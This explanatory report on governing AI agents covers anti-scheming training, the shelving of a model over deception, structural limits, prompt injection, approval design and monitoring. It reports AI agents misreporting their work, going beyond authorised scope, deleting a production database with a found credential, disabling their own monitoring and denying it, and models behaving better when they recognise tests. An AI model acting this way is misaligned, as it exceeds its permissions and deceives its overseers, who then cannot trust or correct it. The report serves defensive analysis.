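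In conversations representative of ordinary use, the improvement was much smaller. Deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, and the company did not fully understand the gap between them.

Part of the explanation may be that models recognise tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. Both the anti-scheming training and ordinary capability training made models more aware of evaluation. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better because they thought they were being tested. OpenAI acknowledged a worse possibility, that such training can teach a model to conceal its behaviour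 more carefully, which would look the same as success from the outside.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered more kinds of failure and used AI agents as the researchers. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems. These included power seeking, which the team defined as covert acquisition or harmful action for a gratuitous advantage, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

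The team scored a method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. If a model scores 60 out of 100 before training and 80 after it, the method has closed half the gap. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the team combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, compared with 33% under an ordinary average. This made it hard to score well by fixing one narrow symptom.

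For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But on sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs that the team used for comparison.

Most of the target models were very small, with two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But in a separate early test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on this data, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This result took only about 2,400 examples, which suggests that reducing a known problem may take fairly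 few resources.

The method needs a benchmark to improve against, so it cannot address a failure that nobody has thought to measure, and some failures may appear only when agents work for days. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains last after a developer trains the model heavily on other tasks, as developers usually do.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's experience in autumn 2026 suggests that such gains may not last. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when it faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's September announcement of its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better alignment to changes throughout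 training, from what the initial data contained to how the model's work was graded in reinforcement learning.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it announced that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. The safeguard that worked was testing before release, together with the company's willingness to act on the results.

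Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early, which helps to explain why this behaviour is hard to train away. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that has learned to do so can treat a payment limit as another obstacle. Training for persistence may therefore conflict with training for restraint at the point where instrumental behaviour begins. However, OpenAI had not established the cause of the regression and planned to investigate it.

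Later models improved somewhat. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 Terra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to disclose honestly what had blocked it, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, so its good results are harder to interpret than they would have been a year earlier.

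A company ran these tests on its own products, and each test measures something slightly different. Even so, a fall from 48% to zero is hard to dismiss, and it is evidence that the behaviour is not inevitable. But the next version regressed, so one model passing is not enough reason to treat the problem as solved.

### What training leaves behind, and what barriers let through

Supporters of added safeguards point out that even a low rate of misuse adds up, since one misuse per thousand runs means a thousand cases in a million runs. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each case could do. A thousand small payments that the bank can reverse would be a nuisance, but even one irreversible disaster would be unacceptable.

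Even a model that shows no misuse in testing may still misbehave at a low rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misuse in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So a developer who sees no misuse in 3,000 test runs can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in a thousand, which still allows up to a thousand cases in a million runs. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million runs without misuse, in tests that closely resemble real use and that the model does not recognise as tests.

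A barrier added on top of training helps a great deal if the two fail independently. The table combines o3's rates from the anti-scheming study with a hypothetical barrier that stops 99% of cases. The study's tests were designed to provoke covert actions, so the absolute rates would probably be lower in normal work.

| Cases per million runs | No barrier | Barrier that stops 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (13%) | 130,000 | 1,300 |
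| After training (0.4%) | 4,000 | 40 |

The figure of 40 is correct only if the barrier stops the same share of cases in both rows. If training mostly removes clumsy attempts and leaves the well-hidden ones, the barrier will stop a smaller share of what remains. If that share fell to 90%, for example, 400 cases would get through.

The best argument for removal is that a barrier is more likely to fail the more often an agent tries to get round it. Suppose that each attempt has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, independently of the others. An agent that makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of getting through, but one that makes a thousand has about a 63% chance. A more capable agent may make more attempts and choose them better, so a barrier that was adequate for last year's model may not be adequate for this year's. An agent with no tendency to look for a way round would not make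 these attempts.

Greater capability also weakens the evidence that training has worked. OpenAI expects more capable models to be better at recognising evaluations and, if they scheme, at hiding it. A developer could then face both weaker barriers and less informative tests. Cohen and colleagues therefore prefer a prohibition that relies on neither barriers nor tests, at least for the most capable long-term planners.

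### Positions that fit together

These views conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. A developer can train an agent to stay within scope and still restrict its access, expecting some misuse to remain. Bostrom took this position on confinement, and Fourie's account is compatible with it. Bengio and colleagues prefer systems without agency, but they also list narrower knowledge, fewer permitted actions and shorter planning horizons as ways to reduce the risk from agents. A government could prohibit the most capable long-term planners and require limits and monitoring for everything else.

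Other combinations of views are inconsistent. Someone who expects barriers to fail against very capable agents cannot also cite those barriers as sufficient reason to deploy such agents before their training has proved reliable. Similarly, someone who argues that models recognise tests cannot justify dropping monitoring on the grounds that the latest model passed them.

The removal process also depends on limits and monitoring. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents that developed the training methods could not reach the final test data, and a separate monitor had to approve their code before it ran. A later review of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. Most of these cases were fairly harmless, because the agent had only resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance, but in a few the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer. OpenAI had briefly paused training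 of its most capable systems that autumn. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

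## Limits on what an agent can reach and do

Disconnecting a model from the internet is more reliable than telling it not to use the internet, because an instruction works only if the model follows it. Security engineers want the most important limits to hold whatever the model tries to do, so that safety doesn't depend on predicting its behaviour.

### Instructions and structural limits

In the May 2026 version of its framework, IMDA distinguishes prompt-layer controls, which are instructions in the text that the model reads, from structural controls, which are fixed rules in the software around the model. If an agent should not use a certain tool, IMDA recommends blocking its access instead of telling it not to use the tool. If an agent must follow steps in a set order, the deployer should build that order into the software. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" its instructions.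 Users also word their instructions differently, whereas an organisation can apply one structural rule to everyone.

The invoice agent's three earlier actions show the difference.

| What the agent did | Instruction in the prompt | Structural limit |
|---|---|---|
| Used the manager's credential to pay 14,000 euros | Pay no more than 10,000 euros | The payment tool accepts only the agent's own credential and refuses larger amounts |
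| Carried on paying after six o'clock | Stop at six | The agent's credential expires at six |
| Switched off the duplicate alert | Leave the alerts on | The agent's account cannot change settings |

Structural limits also help against people who try to misuse an agent. Anyone who sends the manufacturer an invoice can put text in front of its agent, including a hidden sentence that tells it to pay a different account. Security specialists call this prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes as David C, explains why it is hard to prevent. A language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and document. David C calls such models "inherently confusable"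 and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. He advises constraining what the system can do, using safeguards that do not rely on a language model.

Prompt injection differs from instrumental behaviour because an outsider supplies the aim. But the payment tool blocks a 14,000-euro payment whether a fraudster tricked the agent, the agent misread the invoice, or it was looking for the quickest way to finish. The deployer can limit the loss without knowing which happened.

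In an SC Media column after the Hugging Face incident, Ziv Karliner, who runs the security vendor Pillar Security, argued that an agent's conclusion that an action would help with its task must never give it permission to act. Agents take instrumental actions because they help with the task, so an agent that could authorise itself on those grounds would have no effective limit. In Karliner's invoice example, an agent might read financial records and propose corrections, but it should need separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details or issue a payment.

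Structural limits work only for rules that software can check. A payment tool can check an amount, but it can't easily verify that a consultant did three days' work. IMDA accepts that a model-based safeguard may work best where fixed rules cannot define the risk, as with harmful content. IMDA recommends adding more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

### Four principles from 1975

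Much of this advice goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on protecting information in shared computers. The paper lists eight design principles, four of which are especially relevant to agents.

The principle of **least privilege** is to give programs and users only the access they need. This limits the damage from a mistake and makes the mistake easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have caused it. If only one agent can issue payments, the accounts department knows which agent to check when a payment goes wrong.

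**Denial by default** means that an agent can access only what its designer has explicitly allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes the designer's mistakes safer and easier to notice. If the accounts department leaves a folder off the agent's list of permitted folders, the agent cannot do some of its work and somebody soon complains. If the department instead lists forbidden folders and forgets one, the agent can read that folder and probably nobody notices. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this default to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in.

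**Checking every access.** The system should check each request against the requester's current authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. To do this, it must reliably identify who made the request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the finance manager lowers the agent's limit at noon, a payment tool that relies on a check from that morning will keep allowing the old amount.

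**Separation of privilege.** A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, provided that different people or programs hold the keys, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the examples of a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. Similarly, the invoice agent could prepare a change to a supplier's bank details, and a clerk could confirm it from a separate user account.

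These principles don't all prevent the same mistakes. Denial by default would not have kept the invoice agent away from the manager's credential, because the credential was in a folder that also held invoices, and that folder would have been on the permitted list. Separation of privilege would also have failed if the manager's credential was the second key. Checking that whoever presented the credential was the manager would have stopped the agent from using it.

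Permissions can also change. Saltzer and Schroeder asked how one would find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file. One would have to check his current access, but also whether he could change the access rule, whether he could change who may change it, and so on. An agent that can edit its own permissions effectively has every permission it could give itself.

Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may still be acceptable. Least privilege is particularly hard to apply to agents. A conventional payroll program needs the same files every month, whereas an agent plans its own steps and may need something that nobody predicted. IMDA notes that most current authorisation systems have fixed permissions, while agents in complex settings need permissions that change with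 the task and the risk. It recommends a clear way for an agent to request more access. Without one, staff who are tired of seeing the agent fail may give it access to everything.

### Identities and short-lived credentials

A system can check an agent's permissions only if it can identify the agent. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically, and linking the agent to an accountable person or department. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. IMDA also wants a central register of agents, so that organisations can find and remove agents they no longer need.

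Suppose three agents and a clerk share one account. If a strange payment appears, the log shows only that the payment came from that account. If the manager closes the account, she stops all four. With separate identities, she can stop one agent and let the others carry on.

This becomes harder when an agent works for several people or starts other agents to help it. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. An invoice agent that works for both a junior clerk and the finance manager therefore needs different limits for each, and the payment system has to identify who made each request.

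A credential should also expire. IMDA recommends limiting an agent's authority to a fixed time or session and preventing the agent from passing it on. If a credential lasts ninety days and leaks at a random moment during that time, whoever finds it can use it for another forty-five days on average. If it lasts eight hours, the average is four hours. This benefit disappears if the agent can renew the credential without any check. Expiry can interrupt useful work. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised this difficulty when they discussed withdrawing access to a file while someone was using it.

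Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm that contributed a case study to IMDA's framework, gives its payroll agent new authority for each monthly run. The human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses and the maximum total transfer. Protected hardware then checks every action against these terms, and blocks and logs anything outside them. The case study describes a design and includes no independent test of it, but it shows how a deployer can combine several of the 1975 principles in one credential.

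### Sandboxes and read-only access

A sandbox restricts the environment an agent runs in. IMDA recommends sandboxes with limited network and data access, particularly for agents that run code, since a program can do many things its author did not intend.

The boundary of a sandbox is easy to draw in the wrong place. Karliner's team presented seven case studies in which sandboxes around popular coding tools failed because of how the restricted agents interacted with trusted software outside. Karliner concluded that the security boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. Suppose the invoice agent works in a sandbox with no connection to the bank and writes its proposed payments to a file. If the bank software automatically loads that file every night and pays whatever it lists, the agent is making payments. The sandbox protects as intended only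 if a person or another program checks the file before any payment is made.

Read-only access lets an agent look at records without changing them. The Singapore bank OCBC uses agents to extract information from customers' financial documents and to draft memos about the sources of the customers' wealth. People check the drafts and make the decisions, so an agent's error leads to a bad draft that a reviewer can correct.

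Reading can still cause harm. The invoice agent got its extra authority by reading a credential. An agent can also disclose what it has read. Google and several Singapore government bodies tested agents that fill in applications for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases the agents included irrelevant personal details they were supposed to leave out. Sometimes an agent acted as if it should pass on everything it had received. Clearer instructions might help, but Terminal 3 goes further and keeps salary figures and bank details away from its agent. The agent works with reference codes for employees instead, so it can't disclose those details.

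These distinctions are hard to maintain for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. As IMDA points out, these agents can do whatever a person could do with the same computer and browser. Because they have no separate tool for each action, the deployer has to restrict the accounts they are logged in to.

### Caps, and what they cost

Some tasks require an agent to change things or spend money. In these cases, caps on amounts, rates and running time limit how much can go wrong before someone checks.

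Suppose the manufacturer's American office lets the agent pay small bills. Each payment can be up to $500, the agent can make twenty a day, and a clerk reviews them after seven days. If every payment is fraudulent or mistaken, the office can lose

$500 × 20 × 7 = $70,000

before the review. If the office lowers the cap to $100 and allows only five unreviewed payments a day, the maximum falls to $100 × 5 × 7 = $3,500. The agent can still prepare the other payments, but a clerk has to approve them.

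| Cap per payment | Unreviewed payments a day | Days until review | Maximum exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 20 | 7 | $70,000 |
| $100 | 20 | 7 | $14,000 |
| $500 | 20 | 1 | $10,000 |
| $100 | 5 | 7 | $3,500 |

Exposure is the most the office could lose, which may be far more than it should expect to lose. The calculation also assumes that the review happens on time and catches every bad payment. If the clerk misses one review, the exposure doubles.

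The tighter limits delay work. Suppose twenty bills arrive each day and the tighter limits leave fifteen for the clerk. If each takes half a minute, that is less than eight minutes of work. But if the clerk has time for only ten a day, the backlog grows by five a day and reaches 35 after a week. Late payment also costs money. If the fifteen bills average $300 and the office misses a 2% discount for prompt payment on all of them, it loses $90 a day, or $630 over seven days.

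For that $630, the office reduces its maximum loss by $66,500. If every week were either normal or one in which the agent lost as much as the limits allow, the tighter limits would be worth their cost when the chance of a bad week was above about 0.95%. If the bank could recover half of the lost money, that threshold would double.

A daily review may be a better choice than a lower cap. It reduces the exposure from $70,000 to $10,000 without delaying any payments, and checking twenty payments a day takes no longer in total than checking 140 once a week.

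Rate limits matter even when the total is capped. If an agent may spend $70,000 a week at any speed, it can spend all of it in the first minute. If it may spend only $10,000 a day, a clerk who notices a problem on the first evening can still stop the other $60,000 from being spent. A cap on failed attempts also helps, because each attempt gives the agent another chance to get round a barrier.

A limit on running time works similarly for tasks without a natural count, such as searching through old records. It stops an agent that is repeating itself or has drifted from its task. The deployer has to choose a sensible limit, because stopping a job halfway can leave records worse than before.

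### Permitted actions that add up to harm

An agent can keep each action within its limits and still produce an overall result that the limits were meant to prevent. For example, if the limit is 10,000 euros per payment, the invoice agent can settle the 14,000-euro bill in two payments of 7,000. To prevent this, the deployer also needs to limit the total for each invoice or supplier. Terminal 3's ceiling prevents this kind of splitting, perhaps intentionally, because it applies to the whole payroll transfer.

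Limits on totals don't help when the harm comes from a combination of permissions. An agent that may read suppliers' bank details and send emails can send one supplier's details to another, even though each permission looks reasonable on its own. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to sensitive tools.

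Applied strictly, this rule would stop one agent from both reading invoices and paying them. The manufacturer could divide the job. One agent would read the emails and fill in a form with the supplier, amount and order number, and separate software would compare the form with the order before paying. IMDA recommends such structured formats for communication between agents because free text can carry unintended instructions. The form can still contain a wrong amount, but it has no room for a persuasive message.

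Errors can also build up from one step to the next. In IMDA's example, a supply-chain agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps order too much or too little stock. Each order may be normal in size, so a cap on single orders would not catch the problem. Several agents can cause a similar problem together. Ten agents with an exposure of $3,500 each have a combined exposure of $35,000, which the finance manager may never have approved.

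Since nobody can list every harmful combination, deployers also need to test the limits they set. The Singapore consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal system at the property company City Developments, in which agents answer questions about the business. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. They logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about areas those accounts could not access, then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. This kind of test can detect an agent disclosing restricted information even when nobody has opened a forbidden file.

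### Approval for acts that nobody can undo

Caps help little when one action does all the harm. IMDA recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, makes a payment or sends a message to outsiders, and before other high-stakes or unusual actions.

In an Australian case from August 2026, a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the assistant reserved classes beyond the period the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not undo the removal. The gym relied on its booking rules, but they did not prevent either action, and the user had not explicitly approved how the assistant got the booking. After ABC News reported the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, advised people to review and approve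 their agents' actions and to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

Requiring approval for every action would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Dayos, a business software company, sorted the requests to its IT department by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

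Dayos lets its agent handle access requests alone, on the grounds that these actions are fully reversible. This seems too generous, because an administrator can withdraw access in seconds but can't make someone forget a document they have already read.

Even when people review an agent's actions, they may stop paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially when it has been reliable. It gets worse as agents improve, because a clerk who has approved a thousand correct payments has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Reviewing many requests also tires people.

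IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean reviewers are approving everything automatically, and very short response times may mean they aren't reading what they approve or reject. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'.

Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. Suppose two clerks each review 400 payments a day. Anna's agent gets 1% of them wrong, and she catches only a fifth of the errors. On average, she rejects 0.8 payments a day and lets 3.2 wrong ones through. Ben's agent gets only 0.2% wrong and he catches nine-tenths of the errors, so he rejects 0.72 and lets 0.08 through. Their override rates are nearly the same, but Anna approves forty times as many wrong payments.

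Response times would help to tell them apart. If comparing an invoice with its order takes half a minute and Anna usually answers in four seconds, she probably isn't making the comparison. But a clerk who knows that someone is timing her can wait before clicking. A more direct test would be to mix in a few invented invoices with known errors and count how many each clerk catches.

How an approval request is written also affects how well people review it. IMDA wants requests to be short and to make the risk clear, and it wants reviewers to give a written justification for high-risk actions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language before it runs them. This helps, but a reviewer who sees only the explanation is relying on the system under review. For a payment, the approval screen should take the amount and account number directly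 from the payment tool.

Another remedy is to ask for approval less often. CodeBuddy reads files without approval but by default asks before it edits them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about this kind of remembered check, although CodeBuddy asks again if it detects something suspicious in a later command. Users and organisations can also choose looser settings for low-risk projects.

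Developers at Singapore's Government Technology Agency can run coding agents in a sandbox, where the agents may carry out some commands without asking for approval each time. The sandbox limits the damage those commands can do, so people can review fewer requests and focus on actions with effects outside it. Using a sandbox this way is much safer than turning approval off and leaving the agent's access unchanged.

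Finally, a deployer has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. IMDA recommends refusing the action if the approver is unavailable or no approval rule covers it. This follows the 1975 principle of denial by default, but it can delay actions such as paying an invoice until an approver is available.

### Staged release and verified access

Deployers rarely know the right limits at the start, and many loosen them gradually. In October 2025, the Government Technology Agency gave two coding agents to its own employees, whom it could train. At first the agents could work only on less critical systems and could not connect to external tools through a common protocol. Meanwhile, the agency set up central logging and a way to connect agents to approved tools. It is now extending access to developers elsewhere in government and plans to include outside contractors later.

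International guidance supports this approach. In ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber security agencies describe the risks of agents and ways to reduce them. ASD advises organisations to deploy agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, ASD also recommends giving agents more autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow.

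That confidence can take a long time to build. With five payments a day, the American office would have 140 payments to examine after four weeks. If none of them involved misuse, the office could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 2%. With twenty payments a day, the figure would be about 0.5%. Tight limits therefore reduce the possible loss but also slow down learning about the agent. A deployer can partly avoid this by having the agent prepare all twenty payments while a clerk approves fifteen of them, since the clerk will see what the agent would have done. A record of small payments may still be a poor guide to large ones, because the agent has not yet faced the obstacles that large payments involve.

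For the most dangerous functions, a deployer can also require verified access, checking who is asking and why before making the function available. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls such a rule a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access and that leaves room for human judgement about whether they need it. To change a supplier's bank details, for example, a clerk might have to prove her identity outside the agent's session, give a reason, and obtain a credential that works only for that supplier, so the agent could not make the change on its own.

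Verified access makes it harder for unauthorised people to use a dangerous function. An agent may still misbehave once an authorised user has unlocked the function, so the time limit, the cap and the second approval remain necessary.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's entire live database and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

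The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to contain the live data. It did this using a credential it had found, which had wider powers than PocketOS realised. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* cautions that some of these details come from the agent's own account and may be unreliable. Nothing in the reports suggests that the agent was trying to do damage. Like the invoice agent with the manager's credential, it used access that its task did not call for because that seemed to solve the problem.

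PocketOS relied on its backups and on the separation between its staging and live systems. The separation failed because the credential worked on both systems. The recent backups were in the same volume as the live data, so one deletion destroyed both (a common-cause failure). According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, Crane said that the cloud provider, Railway, did not ask for confirmation. PocketOS had to go back to a three-month-old backup, and its customers lost reservations and other records they needed that weekend. Railway later restored the data from off-site backups. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blamed both the agent and Railway.

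Checking every access would not have been enough to prevent the deletion, because the credential allowed it. If the credential had been limited to the staging system, the agent's attempt to delete the data would have failed. Requiring a second person to approve deletions would also have helped, as would keeping deleted data for a few days so that the deletion could be reversed.

Michael Vallas, of the security firm Goldilock Secure, recommends using alerts to trigger a physical disconnection of critical systems. For PocketOS, the alert and the disconnection would have had to happen within nine seconds. His other recommendation, which doesn't depend on speed, is to keep backups behind hardware that no software command can override, so that an agent with access to the live system cannot reach them. PocketOS recovered its data because copies survived elsewhere.

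## Monitoring agents and stopping them in time

Nobody at PocketOS had realised how much the agent's credential allowed. Limits often fail in this way because deployers set them to block only the harmful actions they have thought of. They can't list every such action in advance when an agent plans its own steps and may find things they have forgotten about. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that tests before deployment also miss the risks that users and deployers add later, for instance by connecting new tools. Somebody therefore has to monitor agents in use and be able to intervene.

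In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access during training, despite restrictions that should have kept it offline. OpenAI uses a second model to monitor the training of its most capable models, and the company credits that monitor with detecting the incident, according to The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet. The incident led OpenAI to pause training that autumn.

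An automated check can flag anything that is unusual for a given agent or has no clear connection with its task, and a person can then decide whether it matters. This can help catch kinds of harm that nobody has described, which a check can't recognise and a limit can't block. A limit that blocked everything unusual would also stop a lot of good work.

### One payment, from log to repair

Suppose the invoice agent uses the manager's credential to pay 14,000 euros, as before, but this time the manufacturer monitors it. The afternoon might go like this:

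| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Log | The payment system records the agent, the credential, the amount, the supplier and the order |
| 14:02:11 | Automated check | A rule finds that the credential belongs to someone other than the agent |
| 14:02:12 | Alert | The system holds the agent's next payments and notifies the clerk on duty |
| 14:09 | Human decision | The clerk phones the manager, who knows nothing about the payment |
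| 14:10 | Suspension | The clerk withdraws the agent's access and cancels the manager's credential |
| 14:30 | Repair | The department checks whether it owed the money, searches the log for earlier uses of the credential and clears it from the shared folder |

The log has to be kept where the agent can't change it. IMDA recommends making records of an agent's failures impossible to delete. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber advises companies never to rely on an agent's own account of its work, and to compare its claims with a separate record of its actions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

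The check in this example is a simple rule. IMDA also suggests alerts when an agent repeats the same tool call too many times within a set period, statistical methods for detecting unusual behaviour, and agents that monitor other agents. It advises organisations to concentrate on high-risk actions, such as payments and database changes.

Each kind of alert needs a planned response. Under IMDA's guidance, a low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may justify halting the agent until a person has looked into it. The agent's 14,000-euro payment had already gone through when the alert arrived, so the hold could affect only later payments. The department should also record failed attempts, as airlines do with near misses.

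### Identifiers and activity logs

The check worked only because the payment system could identify which agent was acting. For this purpose, Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which are marks attached to an agent's output, such as a line in its request to a bank's software. They show the recipient that an agent is acting, and possibly which agent. A designer has to decide which outputs carry the mark, who can see it and how specific it is. A payment probably needs a mark more than a draft memo does. A general mark would show a supplier that it is dealing with a machine, but only a unique one would help an investigator find the agent.

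Chan and colleagues also proposed attaching an agent card, a short description of the agent, to its identifier. The card could list the results of safety tests, the agent's tools and permissions, the goal its user has set, and the people and companies responsible for it. If an agent were running a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier on its transactions to find its card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

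Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that people can reconstruct events later. The deployer can usually see all of these, whereas a tool's provider sees only the requests to that tool. Both records can be necessary. In the example, the bank's log would attribute the 14,000-euro payment to the manager, and only the manufacturer's log would show that the agent had made it.

These measures work only if the deployer is willing to keep records. Someone who downloads a model and runs an agent on their own hardware can leave out the identifier and the log. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could watch for very large deployments of this kind, but they would miss a single agent on a laptop.

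In 2024, Chan and colleagues wanted more research on these measures before anyone required them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) found that visibility was still limited, although it noted that agents can produce more detailed records of their work than people do. By 2026, IMDA was treating logging as a basic part of an agent, and OpenAI was monitoring entire sequences of actions by GPT-6 Astra and similar models used inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company extended this kind of monitoring to all external work in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools. These steps help organisations trace their own agents, but they do little for a supplier who receives a strange request and wants to know whose agent sent it.

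A complete log also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. Zack Korman, who runs the security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs" of its agents' break-ins but caught none of them. According to Semafor, outside investigators in the Hugging Face case found about 1,300 transcripts of individual agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read each one and 65,000 hours to read them all.

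OpenAI claims in its technical report on the incident that the guardrails on its production systems would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a suitable check but was not using it on these agents.

### A hundred bad actions in a million

Nobody can read everything the agents do, so an automated check has to select which actions people review. This is difficult when bad actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are out of bounds. A check catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. The table compares this check with one that wrongly flags only 0.01%.

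| | 1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts a day | 95 | 95 |
| False alerts a day | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 49% |
| Review time at five minutes per alert | 841 hours | 16 hours |
| Reviewers on eight-hour days | 105 | 2 |

The first check produces an average of 105 false alerts for every real one, even though it sounds accurate. A reviewer would probably start dismissing its alerts quickly. With the second check, nearly half of the alerts are real, and two people can almost review them all.

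Reducing false alarms would cut the reviewers' workload much more than catching more of the bad actions would. If the first check caught 99 of the day's 100 bad actions instead of 95, the company would still need about 105 reviewers. The easy way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold for an alert, but the check will then usually miss more of the bad actions.

Suppose a second check examines only the 10,094 alerts from the first, rejects 99% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones. It would pass on about 100 false alerts and 90 real ones, which two reviewers can handle. Because it examines only about 1% of all actions, it can be much slower and more expensive than the first check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence of this kind, starting with activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations.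 A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow in turn before people respond.

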